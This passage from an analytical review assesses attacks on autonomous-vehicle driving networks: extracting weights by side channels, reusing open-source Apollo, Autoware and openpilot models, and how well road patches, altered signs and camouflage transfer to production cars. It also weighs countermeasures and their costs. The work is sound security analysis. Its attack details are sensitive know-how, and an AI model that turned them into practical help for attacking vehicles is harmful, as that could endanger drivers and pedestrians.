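To copy the tracker, an attacker needs both the detection boxes that go in and the track histories that come out, and both normally stay inside the car's computer. The car's display shows only a rough version of the tracker's output. Braking reveals even less, because the planner can brake equally hard for several different forecasts.

### How far the laboratory is from a car

*Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (Aaryan and Zhou, 2026), a survey of attacks involving heat and power in automated vehicles, rates BarraCUDA's relevance to them as "analogical" rather than direct. This seems right because, although the Jetson boards resemble some vehicle computers, a result on one chip doesn't establish how strongly another leaks.

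Tesla's older computers contain Nvidia chips and so are closer to the Jetson boards, but an attacker doesn't need a side channel because their storage is unencrypted. A side channel would be worthwhile on the newer computers, but the attacker would need a second one that runs networks of the attacker's choosing, which would be hard to arrange on Tesla's own accelerator. Extracting the encryption key by fault injection looks easier.

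The negative result from Qaiss and colleagues is weaker evidence about a car like the Tesla that Tencent studied than about a network that uses 16-bit floating-point numbers. That Tesla computed with 8-bit integers, which don't suffer from floating-point rounding. Qaiss and colleagues accept that integer networks may be easier to extract, but leave the question open. The loss of variety in deep layers would presumably still hinder an attacker, as would the need to guess several weights at once on chips that add several products in one step.

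The hardware attacks recovered between 288 and 9,564 parameters, while a detector typically has millions. The eight-layer network in the simulation classifies images of 32 by 32 pixels, while the Tesla's camera images were 1,280 by 960. Larger images don't by themselves add weights, but a detector usually needs a deeper network because it has to find many objects at different distances instead of choosing one label.

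The attacker must also control, or at least know, the exact numbers that enter the network's first layer. Pointing a camera at a known picture is not enough, because light, lens and sensor noise all change those numbers. Tencent avoided this by inserting images after the camera, at a best rate of one trial per second. At that rate, the 20 million traces that BarraCUDA could require would take 231 days, by which time the manufacturer would probably have replaced the network. The 100,000 traces from the later attack would take little more than a day.

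A driving computer runs other programs alongside its networks, and these could obscure the signal. Aaryan and Zhou measured this effect on a cruder side channel, consisting of the temperature, clock speed and power readings that ordinary programs can access. On a workstation, these readings identified which of four networks was running with a score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.58 when another program also used the graphics processor. The experiment provides little evidence about a radio probe placed directly over a chip, but BarraCUDA also lists simultaneous programs among the limitations of its attack.

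None of these methods would let a bystander copy a passing car's models. *Kraken* detected leakage through glass, from a metre away, while a desktop graphics card ran a language model, but it describes this part of the work as exploratory. A bystander would also not know the models' inputs. These experiments best fit an attacker who has a computer identical to the car's on a workbench and plenty of time.

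### Countermeasures and their cost

When the BarraCUDA team reported its attack, Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access. A robotaxi operator can try to do that, but a company that sells cars can't, because the buyer may be the attacker.

Other defences weaken the signal or break its link to the weights. Metal shielding blocks some of the emission, and added noise hides it. The chip can also change the order of its multiplications from run to run, so the attacker no longer knows which weight is in use at any moment. Masking combines each value with a random number before the chip computes with it, so the bits an attacker can observe no longer depend directly on the secret value.

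Mohammadi and colleagues compare the drawbacks of such defences, but only in general terms. Shielding hardly slows the chip but takes up space and is expensive. Added noise uses more power. Masking slows the computation and uses somewhat more power, and changing the order of operations also takes more time and power. Delay is a particular problem for driving because if a defence made a car travelling at 30 metres per second react a tenth of a second later, the car would cover another three metres before it began to brake.

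A lower-overhead countermeasure on some chips is to start the running sum with the layer's bias, a constant that the network normally adds at the end. The attacker can't then assume that the sum starts at zero and has to guess the bias and the first weight together, a total of 32 bits instead of 16. BarraCUDA suggests this for networks that use 16-bit floating-point numbers. It doesn't work for the 8-bit networks tested in the paper, because those store the bias in a different format.

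Many of these defences require a new chip or control over the order in which an existing chip performs its operations. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *No TPU Left Behind*, developed a defence that requires neither, for Google's Edge TPU, a small commercial accelerator whose design and order of operations they could not change. They train several versions of each layer, with different weights but nearly the same function, and randomly pick one version of each for every run. Two versions of each of ten layers give 1,024 combinations. The attacker's traces then come from changing weights, which weakens the correlations.

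In its strongest configuration, this defence changed the network's accuracy by less than 1% and brought most of the network below the usual threshold of a statistical test for leakage. That is good evidence of a weaker signal, but some layers stayed above the threshold, and an attacker with more traces may still find a signal that the test missed. The network also takes up more memory and runs more slowly as the number of versions grows. For image layers, the chip calculates every version and multiplies the unwanted results by zero, because it can't choose one version and skip the rest. If using two versions doubled a detector's running time from 40 to 80 milliseconds, the car would wait 40 milliseconds longer for each set of boxes.

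Defences against copying a network from its answers cost less but don't suit a car as well. An online service can limit the number of queries, round its answers or add noise to them. An owner who controls the car's computer doesn't need to use such a service, and rounding the boxes inside the driving stack would also give the tracker less accurate data. The manufacturer can still limit what leaves the computer by drawing nearby cars at approximate positions on the display. This doesn't affect driving, and it gives someone who records the screen much less precise data for training a copy.

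## What open-source driving stacks publish and which vehicles run them

If a developer has put its model weights online, an attacker can download them instead of breaking into a computer or recording a chip's radio emissions. For this reason, Lou and colleagues expect their attack to be easier against vehicles with open-source software. Whether they are right depends on what developers publish and whether any vehicle on the road runs the published version.

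Three open-source projects appear most often in attack papers. Apollo is the driving platform of Baidu, a Chinese internet company that also operates robotaxis. Autoware belongs to a non-profit foundation, and the Japanese company Tier IV does much of its development. openpilot is driver-assistance software from the American company comma.ai. Owners add it to an ordinary car by mounting a small device behind the windscreen. In January 2026, Nvidia also released Alpamayo, a driving model whose weights anyone can download.

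### What the downloads contain

Apollo's *Releases* lists packaged versions up to 9.0, and Apollo's *Release 11.0*, in a copy of the repository, adds notes for two later versions. Since version 9.0, Apollo's default LiDAR detector has been CenterPoint, and its default camera detector has combined two networks, YOLOX and YOLO3D. Baidu supplies pre-trained models, which developers can train further on a small amount of their own labelled data. Version 10.0 added camera-only detectors.

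The tracking model is less valuable to an attacker. Jha and colleagues, who attacked the public version of Apollo in a simulator, describe a common design that has no trained parts and uses a Kalman filter (a standard motion filter) to follow each object. Someone with the code and settings for such a tracker therefore has the whole tracker.

Apollo's prediction model mixes trained and hand-written parts. According to its documentation page *prediction evaluator*, the software first estimates how likely a road user is to take each possible path. One evaluator does this with cost functions, while others use small networks whose files are in the project's data folder. A second component then turns the result into a trajectory. *Data Driven Prediction Architecture for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) explains that, for vehicles that need special caution, a network forecasts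 the next three seconds and a Kalman filter, whose formula anyone can read, extends the forecast to eight.

Autoware also publishes all three components. Its LiDAR detectors come with downloadable weights, its tracker uses Kalman filters, and its standard predictor applies hand-written rules to the lanes on a detailed map. Lou and colleagues cite Autoware.AI, an earlier generation of the software that the foundation no longer maintains.

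openpilot has no such division. One driving model takes the camera images and outputs a path for the car, the lane lines and an estimate of where the car ahead is and how it will move. Ordinary code then compares that estimate with the car's radar. The weights are in the public repository along with the code.

Alpamayo is also a single network, but it is far larger, with about 10 billion parameters. It takes video from several cameras and produces a planned path and a written explanation of the plan. Nvidia offers it mainly as a teacher model, from which developers can derive smaller models with different weights for their vehicles.

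| Project | Version and licence | Detection | Tracking | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 11.0; Apache 2.0 | Code and trained weights | Code; rule-based | Code; trained networks combined with rules |
| Autoware | Core and Universe, its current generation; Apache 2.0 | Code and trained weights | Code; rule-based | Code; standard predictor is rule-based |
| openpilot | 0.10 series, begun in 2025; MIT, with some parts under other licences | Part of one network with public weights | Rule-based matching with radar | Mostly part of the same network |
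| Alpamayo | Alpamayo 1; Apache 2.0 for the code, non-commercial licence for the weights | No separate model; one network with public weights | No separate model | No separate model |

The third route in Lou and colleagues' threat model is feasible for an attacker who only wants the files. The attacker can download a detector, a tracker and a predictor that work together, with their weights, for free and without deceiving anyone.

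### Baidu's robotaxis and public Apollo

The best evidence that the software in Baidu's vehicles resembles the public version is six years old. In 2020, Xu and colleagues at Baidu wrote that the company had deployed their prediction system on several fleets in China and the United States. They also presented its design as that of the prediction module in the open-source Apollo platform. The training data came from 1,000 hours of driving in Lincoln MKZ cars with a 64-beam LiDAR, and the cars used public Apollo 5.0 to detect obstacles.

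Yet the same paper shows how they could differ. For vehicles that need no special caution, a network estimates the probability of each manoeuvre, and the software then scores the candidate trajectories:

score = probability × e^(−C), where C = θ₁ × C_acc + θ₂ × C_turn + θ₃ × C_collision

The three costs rise with hard acceleration, sharp cornering and closeness to the automated vehicle's own planned path. The constants θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ represent local driving habits, which Xu and colleagues call "dramatically different" between operating areas. They wrote a program that finds new constants for each area because tuning them by hand took too long.

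Suppose a car at a junction is equally likely to go straight or turn left, and going straight would require harder acceleration. The car is too far away for the collision cost to matter. The costs are invented, and the second city's constants differ from the first's only in θ₂, which is 2 instead of 1.

| Manoeuvre | Probability from the network | C_acc | C_turn | Score in the first city | Score in the second city |
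|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Left | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.089 | 0.033 |

The forecast is a left turn in the first city and straight ahead in the second, although the network and its weights are identical. An attacker with the right weights but the wrong city's constants would test the attack against the wrong forecast. The collision cost complicates this further by making the forecast for another car depend on where the victim was already planning to go.

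Baidu has given reason to doubt that its taxis run the published weights. In the notes for Apollo 6.0 to 9.0, it says that the models are for research only and discourages commercial use. It would be odd for Baidu to then carry paying passengers with those models, though it could. Baidu also sells a driver-assistance product to carmakers. Apollo's *Autonomous Driving* describes the product's perception system as UniBEV, a name that doesn't appear in the notes for the public releases.

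The newer releases are harder to judge because the notes for 10.0 and 11.0 don't repeat the research-only warning, and Gasgoo's *Baidu launches Apollo Open Platform 10.0 to advance autonomous driving development* presents version 10.0 as built around Baidu's own foundation model for driving. Version 10.0 may therefore share an origin with the taxis' software, but they may not share weights, since a company can derive many networks from one foundation model, as Waymo does with its teacher and student models. According to Baidu's notes, the new camera-based perception runs at up to 5 frames a second on one Nvidia Orin chip. A taxi travelling at 15 metres per second would cover three metres between frames, so this build looks better suited to slower vehicles.

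Apollo 11.0 is aimed at slower vehicles, namely delivery vans, street sweepers, security patrol vehicles and campus shuttles. These vehicles are more likely than robotaxis to run something close to public Apollo, but attack papers rarely mention them. However, Apollo's documentation describes the platform as a template for partners to customize, and the 11.0 notes encourage developers to retrain the models on their own data. A street sweeper operator who did so would have weights that nobody else has.

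In about 2,000 simulated drives, Jha and colleagues' malware forced public Apollo into emergency braking in 640 of 851 runs (75.2%), compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) for false movements at random times. This is good evidence about public Apollo in a simulator. Baidu's taxis may have a more accurate detector and a motion filter set to match, which would leave the malware less room to shift an object's apparent position unnoticed, so the 75.2% figure is weak evidence about a taxi in Wuhan.

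Tier IV has put Autoware-based automated buses on public roads in Japan, but the Autoware repository doesn't show which weights a particular bus loads.

### Cars that run the public weights

The model that openpilot publishes can be the same file that runs in a car. The project's page, *openpilot*, lists more than 300 supported cars and a device called the comma four. An owner who installs the standard release gets it from the same public source an attacker can use, so the attacker doesn't have to infer the weights from a paper, a court case or a scrapped circuit board.

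An attacker would still have to know which release the car runs. During setup, the owner can enter an address to install custom software instead of the standard version, and people have published many modified versions. A passer-by might recognize the device behind the windscreen but couldn't tell which software is installed on it.

A car running openpilot also uses some closed-source software. When Sato and colleagues installed openpilot on a 2019 Toyota Camry, it took over lane centering, lane-departure warnings and adaptive cruise control, but Toyota's own systems still handled forward-collision warning and automatic emergency braking. An attacker with openpilot's code would not have the code for those two functions.

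### What the files leave out

Even an exact copy of the weights doesn't include the calibration values that the vehicle uses to correct for its cameras' mounting angles. If a camera points one degree further left than the attacker assumes, the attacker's estimate of where a car 30 metres away appears will be off by about half a metre. That is more than the 0.4-metre error that pulled the parked car into the victim's path in the earlier example.

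A different sensor can require a different network. Apollo's *Disclaimer Hardware* warns that developers who use devices certified only for data collection may have to label new data and train new models to get the same perception performance. An operator who replaces the LiDAR in Baidu's reference design may therefore have to replace the public weights too.

An attacker also benefits from knowing the software's limits on steering and braking. The openpilot version that Sato and colleagues studied restricted how fast the steering angle could change. Fooling the network in a single frame could move a car travelling at 45 miles per hour sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres, so their attack had to work on many frames in a row. They knew the limit because the code was public. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues cite a study in which attacks that fooled a model often did not make the vehicle fail,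 largely because the attacks' designers had ignored physical properties such as steering rates and sensor positions. On a vehicle with closed-source software, an attacker would have to discover those properties some other way, along with any separate safety check that can overrule the driving model.

### The road-patch experiment

Sato and colleagues' study is the clearest example of an attack that depended on public weights. They used gradients from openpilot 0.7.0, released in December 2019, to design a patch that would steer a car out of its lane while the lane lines stayed visible and correct. They chose openpilot partly because it was the only open-source production system of its kind and partly because reviewers had rated it close to Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise.

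The main test used 40 ten-second clips from public recordings of a Toyota RAV4 in California, half from highways and half from local roads. Each clip had one attack to the left and one to the right, making 80 scenarios. A computer drew the patch into the images, calculated how the car would move, and adjusted the next images to match. An attack succeeded if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, the time an average driver needs to react to a hazard. Leaving the lane meant moving sideways 0.735 metres on a highway or 0.285 metres on a local road.

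The attack succeeded in 97.5% of the scenarios when it used the least visible pattern and in all of them when it used either of the two stronger patterns. The successful attacks took about 0.9 seconds on average, so even an attentive driver would usually have reacted too late.

Sato and colleagues also tested a cruder attack. They painted straight white lines into the same area, tried every combination of end points on the model and kept the best. With an area 36 metres long, the lines succeeded in 53.75% of scenarios and the optimized patch in 100%. At 12 metres, the lines succeeded in 2.5% and the patch in 66%. Using gradients evidently helped most when the attacker had little space. But the researchers also needed access to openpilot's model to choose the lines, so an attacker without any access would probably have done worse.

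The researchers tested parts of the attack separately. For safety, and because they had no private test track, they did not test a full-sized patch on a real road with a moving car. In one test, they pointed openpilot's own camera device at a printed road at one-twelfth scale. The software's steering output was 24.5 degrees to the left with the patch, close to the 23.4 degrees predicted by the design, and 0.9 degrees to the right without it. The effect persisted under 12 lighting conditions. In a driving simulator, the car hit a barrier or an oncoming truck in every run, from 18 starting positions.

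In the last trial, the researchers drove the Camry at about 28 miles per hour towards cardboard boxes beside its lane and replaced the network's output with output recorded during a simulated attack. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten without it. Toyota's collision warning sounded in five of the runs with the attack, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the emergency brake never engaged. The trial is strong evidence of what a car does once its lane detector is wrong, but it didn't test whether a patch on that road would cause the error. The evidence for that comes from the miniature and the computer-generated images.

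Drivers might also notice something 36 metres long. Sato and colleagues showed 100 people a series of pictures from the driver's seat and asked whether they would take over. Even with the most visible pattern, fewer than a quarter would have done so before the attack took effect. But this was an online survey with still pictures, and the participants might have been more careful in a moving car.

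### What has changed in openpilot since 2019

The software in the experiment is almost seven years old. At the time, openpilot supported just over 80 car models and steered midway between the lane lines it had detected. comma.ai later moved to a network that outputs the car's path directly, so Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues list openpilot among end-to-end systems. With version 0.10, the company began training the driving model inside a learned simulation of the road.

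The old patches were designed to bend detected lane lines, so they may have little effect on a car that no longer depends on those lines in the same way. Their 97.5% success rate shouldn't be applied to a car on the road today. But comma.ai still publishes the weights, and an attacker can still compute gradients from them. Computing them may even be simpler now, because less of the steering calculation that blocked Sato and colleagues' gradients is outside the network.

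### Free files and the cost of a match

Lou and colleagues' claim of a lower overhead covers both getting a working set of models and establishing that the victim's vehicle runs those same models. Open source reduces the work of getting the models to almost nothing, but the projects differ greatly in how hard it is to establish that the vehicle runs them.

Matching a published model to the one in an openpilot car takes modest effort. There is a limited number of standard releases, an attacker can download all of them, and anyone who owns a device can check that its files are identical to the published ones. An attack can also work on a version it wasn't prepared for. Sato and colleagues tested theirs on three openpilot versions with very different lane-detection networks. It succeeded at least 90% of the time on the version they had prepared it for, and an average of 63% of the time on the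 others. An attacker with an even chance of guessing the version would thus succeed in roughly three cases out of four, at least in computer-generated images.

Confirming that a robotaxi runs the public weights may be as hard as obtaining its models in the first place. The only certain way is to compare the public weights with the taxi's own, and an attacker who could do that would already have the taxi's weights and wouldn't need the public ones. An attacker could instead compare behaviour, by riding in the taxi, watching how it responds to other vehicles and running public Apollo on similar scenes. A clear disagreement would show that something differed, though it might be only the map or a setting. Agreement would be weak evidence that the weights match, because two competent driving systems with different models would both brake for the same pedestrian.

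Open source therefore makes a vehicle's models easier to acquire, in Lou and colleagues' sense, only where the operator installs what the developer published. This is true of many openpilot cars and perhaps some low-speed vehicles built on Apollo or Autoware. For Baidu's taxis, public Apollo is better treated as a very good surrogate model. It has a related design, comes from the same company and is free, but outsiders don't know how closely it matches the taxis' software. How well an attack transfers from such a surrogate to a vehicle running closed software is a separate question.

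Public code also saves an attacker work that is unrelated to the weights. An attacker can learn from it how the parts connect and where a planner is likely to be cautious, and that knowledge stays useful after an operator has retrained every network.

### Whether to publish driving models

Supporters of openness argue that a system's security shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret, because designs leak and the owner may not notice. They also argue that outsiders can find faults in public code and report or repair them. The road-patch study supports the claim that public code helps outsiders find faults, since Sato and colleagues could test openpilot thoroughly but could not test Tesla's or General Motors' systems at all. Buyers therefore know more about openpilot's weaknesses than about its competitors', but this is a poor reason to consider openpilot the weaker product.

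The second half is more doubtful for a trained network. A programmer can often fix an ordinary software bug by changing a few lines and sending out an update, but a network's sensitivity to a strange pattern isn't in any particular line of code. Sato and colleagues tried five simple defences that alter the camera image before it reaches the network, for instance by compressing or blurring it. Each could weaken the attack if applied strongly enough, but the car then also began to leave its lane in normal driving. At settings mild enough not to affect normal driving, the attack still succeeded in 99% to 100% of cases.

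They didn't test more ambitious defences, such as training the network on attacked images. A developer could also replace the network, but an ordinary redesign doesn't seem to remove the weakness reliably, given the average transfer of 63% between openpilot versions. comma.ai hadn't designed those versions to resist this attack, so they don't show what a deliberate effort would achieve.

The comparison with cryptography used to argue for openness is also flawed. A cipher's user can change the key in seconds, but replacing a network's weights means training and testing a new network. Each car also carries a copy of the weights, which may be the same in every car of that model. The difficulty of replacing weights is a reason not to publish those of a vehicle in service. It is an equally strong reason for a manufacturer not to rely on keeping them secret, since a leak would leave every car exposed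 until the network was retrained.

A sounder fix, which Sato and colleagues suggest, is to check the lane the network detects against a detailed map or LiDAR, so that a patch would have to fool two independent sources. Both were rare in consumer cars at the time, partly because a LiDAR for automated driving cost at least $4,000 and maps need constant upkeep. Publishing the model would add less risk for cars with such a check.

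Developers can also publish code without the weights their vehicles currently use. Reviewers could then find ordinary bugs, and researchers could study an older or separately trained network. Withholding openpilot's weights would achieve little, because anyone who owns the device could probably copy them from it. A robotaxi operator keeps its computers in its own depots, so publishing the current weights would give an attacker something otherwise hard to get.

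## How much exact knowledge adds to an attack

An attacker who can't get a vehicle's models, or can't confirm which ones it runs, can prepare the attack on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers. To measure what the attacker loses by doing this, researchers would have to prepare the same attack twice, once on the victim's models and once on others, and try both on the same victim. Few studies do exactly this, because most also change the victim, the number of attempts or the definition of success.

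### What 63% and 31% compare

Lou and colleagues added simulated objects around the parked cars in their 100 recorded scenes and counted how often a parked car's forecast path crossed the victim's planned path at any future moment. They call this the collision rate, though it counts dangerous forecasts, not crashes. An attacker with full knowledge of the victim's models and a budget of 2,000 queries reached a rate of 63%. The budget covers every request to the detector, tracker, predictor and planner.

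For the transfer test, they gave the victim a different predictor, AgentFormer, but still prepared the attack on Trajectron++. With 500 queries, the rate was at most 31%. They call this a black-box test, but the predictor is the only part they describe changing, so the attacker apparently still had the victim's detector and tracker. The 31% therefore applies to an attacker who lacks only the predictor, and an attacker who lacked all three models would probably do worse.

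The difference between 63% and 31% also reflects more than knowledge of the predictor, because the first attack had four times as many queries and the rate rises with the number of queries. In the tests of defences, the undefended rate was 40%, apparently with 100 queries. With the right predictor and the second attack's 500 queries, the rate should therefore be between 40% and 63%, or 9 to 32 percentage points higher than the second attack's 31%.

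Part of that gap exists because AgentFormer is harder to mislead, even for an attacker who has it. When Lou and colleagues disturbed only the newest state, AgentFormer's forecast came within an average of 3.9 metres of the victim's path, compared with 2.7 metres for Trajectron++. A fair test would compare attacks on AgentFormer prepared with and without access to it. Lou and colleagues ran both and plotted the results in an appendix, but they give no collision rates in the text for the attacks prepared with access. Not knowing the predictor probably makes an attack less effective, but by less than the headline gap.

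The physical test can't show how much exact knowledge adds to an attack, because the victim was the researchers' own test car, running models they had trained. The same car had collected the data for planning the attack. The researchers placed two cardboard sheets near a parked Tesla, drove past and fed the recordings into the driving stack. In 18 of 20 runs, the planned path changed by more than a metre. Sheets in random positions had no such effect in any of 10 runs, so the attacker did need some model to choose the positions.

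The attacker also needed to know where the victim would drive. The attack worked in all five runs when the car followed the expected line, but in only two of five when it passed a metre to the left and three of five when it passed a metre to the right. A perfect copy of all three models wouldn't have prevented those failures. Speed mattered less, because Lou and colleagues had searched for positions that worked across a range of speeds. Positions planned at 5 km/h still worked in nine of ten runs at 10 km/h.

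### Thirty combinations on four production cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether attacks prepared on public models work on cars that people can buy. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the manufacturers, they name five models from Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai without saying which four they tested.

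The researchers rebuilt three published attacks that alter a traffic sign so that a detector misses it. They prepared each attack on two public networks, which served as surrogates for the cars' own detectors. The targets were stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. One of the four cars recognized both signs and the other three recognized only one each, which gave five combinations of car and sign. With three attacks and two surrogates for each, there were 30 combinations to test. The researchers drove past every altered sign three times at 5 mph, which took more than two hours per car.

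In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car recognized the sign every time. The other two combinations fooled the car in all three runs. Both involved stop signs and the same car, which still recognized every altered speed-limit sign. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the papers that introduced the attacks had reported transfer rates averaging 51.6%.

Those earlier transfer rates would have been a poor guide to choosing an attack. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while the one with the lowest, 18.9%, produced one of the two successes. The choice of surrogate was also decisive, since each successful attack failed on the same car and sign when Wang and colleagues prepared it on the other network. An attacker could hardly have predicted which combination would work, but one who had the right car could have found out in an afternoon without learning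 any of its model's weights.

The average of 6.67% is also not the chance of fooling a randomly chosen car. Two of the six attacks on the one vulnerable function worked, but none of the 24 on the other four functions did, so a more persistent attacker using the same methods would have gained nothing against those four. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. But they counted all the sales of five brands after testing one model from each of four brands, and a brand may use different systems in different models.

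### Cars that remember a sign

Wang and colleagues showed each of the four cars a sign for one second, hid it for a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car must prevent even a brief detection throughout the approach.

Suppose the approach consists of m periods, each just long enough for the car to memorize a sign, and the attack succeeds in each period with an independent probability f. The chances of success over the whole approach are then:

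hiding a real sign = f^m

making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − f)^m

With f = 0.5 and m = 5, the attacker hides a real sign 3.1% of the time and makes a false one appear 96.9% of the time. Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the four cars, so the low success rate they found isn't evidence that false-sign attacks would also rarely succeed.

They also applied a version of this calculation to printed signs that they had photographed outdoors and shown to research networks. For one pair of attacks, the calculated success rate for hiding a sign was 45.1% with the victim's model and 12.4% without it. For making a sign appear, it was 87.6% with the model and 64.2% without. This suggests that exact knowledge helps more when a single failure would defeat the attack. However, the comparison isn't controlled, because the attacks that used the victim's model targeted one network and the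 transfer attacks targeted six others. For the two other hiding attacks, the calculated rate was higher without the victim's model (14.5% against 6.6%, and 11.0% against 5.2%) because of the choice of targets.

An attack on a predictor is like the false sign in that a single dangerous forecast may be enough to make the victim brake. But a tracker can smooth out a brief error, and Lou and colleagues note that the victim in their attack may resume normal driving once it has passed the attack point.

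Memory can't explain every failed attack. The car that Wang and colleagues fooled had memory, while the other car that recognized stop signs had none and still resisted all six attacks. The researchers suggest that manufacturers may tune recognition separately for each type of sign, but they can't check this because the systems are closed.

### The signs that fooled a car in 2019

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) had much more success in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*. They worked for Harman, a car electronics supplier, and had no access to the network in the car they attacked. They tested altered speed-limit signs on a track in Israel, with the car travelling at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the signs fooled the car, and those signs did so on almost every lap.

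They printed only a small fraction of the signs they had designed. They displayed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen in front of a camera and ran the pictures through a second network. They kept about 100 that fooled this network from more than 90% of the viewing positions, then chose the final set by hand. Without this screening, they had expected fewer than 5% to work on the car. Wang and colleagues didn't screen their signs this way, so their 6.67% is closer to what an attacker gets from a first attempt.

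The two teams also counted success differently. If the car ignored the sign, Morgulis and colleagues recorded a failure because they wanted it to read a wrong speed limit, while Wang and colleagues recorded a success because they wanted it to miss the sign. Morgulis and colleagues also counted it as a success when the car's recognition system froze for about a minute, which they had not intended and could not explain.

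The cars also differed. Morgulis and colleagues tested one unnamed car, at least four model years older than those in the later study. Its recognition system may have worked quite differently. If it stored the signs it recognized, an early misreading might have lasted until the car passed the sign.

The two studies are therefore compatible. A sign prepared on a surrogate will probably fail on a given production car, but an attacker who screens many candidates and then tests the best on the right car may find some that work nearly every time. Morgulis and colleagues report that designing signs takes one to four minutes per image, so a single computer would need between 25 and 100 hours for 1,500 candidates. That is much less work than extracting a network from a chip. But the attacker needs a car to test on, and someone targeting a robotaxi usually can't get one.

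### Camouflage prepared for the wrong detector

Ju and colleagues ran the clearest test of how much a detector's weights help an attacker. Their painted patterns make a vehicle's detected box drift sideways over three camera frames. They prepared patterns on three research detectors and tried each pattern on all three, using recorded scenes with the pattern drawn in by computer. The table gives the shift in the last frame, in metres. A negative number means the box moved the wrong way.

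| Pattern prepared on | Victim runs BEVDet | Victim runs BEVDepth | Victim runs FastBEV++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| BEVDepth | −0.09 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| FastBEV++ | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.47 |

Each column has a single victim, so the differences within a column can't come from some victims being sturdier than others. Preparing the pattern on the wrong detector reduced the shift by at least 70% in every case. Designing it for the wrong type of vehicle reduced the shift by less. A pattern designed for an SUV moved a sedan's box by 0.34 metres, compared with 0.51 metres for a pattern designed for the sedan.

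Ju and colleagues' attack is robust across perception models, as their abstract says, when patterns are prepared separately for each detector. Their transfer results don't support that claim for an attacker who has the wrong detector.

The researchers report how the transferred patterns affected the boxes but not how they affected braking, which can be roughly estimated from another of their experiments. In it, they removed one of the attack's main objectives and prepared the pattern with full knowledge of the detector. This weakened pattern moved the box by 0.12 metres, about as far as the best transferred one, and caused hard braking in 15.8% of scenes with one downstream system and 23.3% with another. The complete attack caused hard braking in 57.5% and 65.0% of scenes with the same two systems. An attacker with the wrong detector might therefore still make the victim brake hard in perhaps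 one scene in five, if the box moves as steadily from frame to frame as it did in that experiment.

Changing everything after the detector made much less difference. Ju and colleagues tried the same patterns on two systems, each with its own tracker, predictor and planner. Hard braking occurred in an average of 55.3% of scenes with the first and 62.2% with the second. An attacker seems not to have needed exact knowledge of either system. But the systems differed in all three parts, so a more vulnerable predictor could have offset a more resistant tracker.

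The highest success rate that Ju and colleagues report, 87.5%, depended on knowledge of the test scenes. They designed the pattern on the same eight scenes with a van that they tested it on. For SUVs and sedans in scenes they hadn't used for the design, the rates ranged from 48.3% to 66.7%.

### Correcting mistakes by watching the victim

The attacker in Sun and colleagues' work doesn't have to get everything right in advance. It stays about 12 metres ahead of the victim, and a rear-facing camera shows whether the victim is turning as intended. If the victim turns too little, the attacker switches the screen on its car to a pattern with a stronger effect.

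They tested this in a simulator on two driving networks, SimLingo and TCP. For each network, the attacker led the victim to the wrong destination on 34 of 39 routes. A single switch of pattern was less reliable, changing the victim's steering in the intended direction 73.3% of the time with SimLingo and 78.8% with TCP. The attacker could recover from these failures because it could see them and try again. If each attempt had an independent one-in-four chance of failing, two in a row would both fail only one time in 16.

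The attacker succeeded less often on longer routes. Across both networks, the attacker succeeded on 25 of 26 routes with one intersection, 23 with two and 20 with three. Sun and colleagues attribute most failures to simulator crashes, traffic lights and narrow roads, not to the patterns.

With feedback, the attacker didn't need to know the victim's planned route or what its network was computing at each moment. Sun and colleagues still needed a network to design the patterns, because they used gradients to prepare them before the drive. The 34 successes reflect the combined effect of the patterns and the feedback, so they don't show how well feedback would make up for a poor surrogate. Feedback would help the attacker in Lou and colleagues' study much less, since the victim passes a parked car once and nobody can rearrange the cardboard in time.

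### An old copy after an update

An attack prepared on a stolen or extracted model may still work after the manufacturer updates the model in the victim's vehicle. The best evidence is the road-patch experiment on openpilot, in which patches made for one version worked more than half the time on versions with very different networks. A minor update would probably have reduced the success rate less.

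If a manufacturer's update replaced one of Ju and colleagues' detectors with another, a pattern based on the old one could become almost useless, though these detectors are separate designs and not successive versions of one product. An update that keeps the design and trains it on more data should weaken the pattern, but less than a complete replacement would. The laboratory work on extracted networks gives some support for this, because attacks transferred better when the copy shared more of its layers with the original. However, that work used small image classifiers, and none of these experiments followed a manufacturer's closed driving network through its actual updates.

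Lou and colleagues tested a defence similar to a model update. They trained the victim's predictor further on examples from their own attack, and the collision rate fell from 40% to 35%. They don't state whether they then reused the original object positions or prepared the attack again on the retrained predictor. If they reused the positions, an old copy of the predictor remained nearly as useful even after an update designed to stop the attack. Otherwise, the result shows only that the training helped little.

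Another of their defences kept the same weights but randomly switched off parts of the perception model on each of five runs. This made an exact copy less useful, because the attacker could no longer predict exactly which box a given arrangement of objects would produce. The collision rate fell from 40% to 18%. The extra runs take computing time that a moving vehicle may not have.

A car like the victim's normally receives the same updates, so an attacker who owns one can repeat the test drive after an update to see whether the pattern still works. Someone with only an old copy of a robotaxi's models can't check this way and might not learn of the update until the attack fails.

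### What to know about each model

General knowledge of predictors seems to give an attacker much of what they need. Trajectron++ and AgentFormer have different designs, but both were most sensitive to the newest state, so an attacker could have learned from either one which moment to target. How well an attack works on a different predictor may also depend on the kind of false movement. Ju and colleagues' boxes drift in one direction over three frames, and almost any predictor should predict that the drift will continue. Lou and colleagues concentrate the error in a single frame and tune it to one predictor, which could explain why their attack lost more of its effect when the predictor changed. This is still a guess, because so few predictors have been tested.

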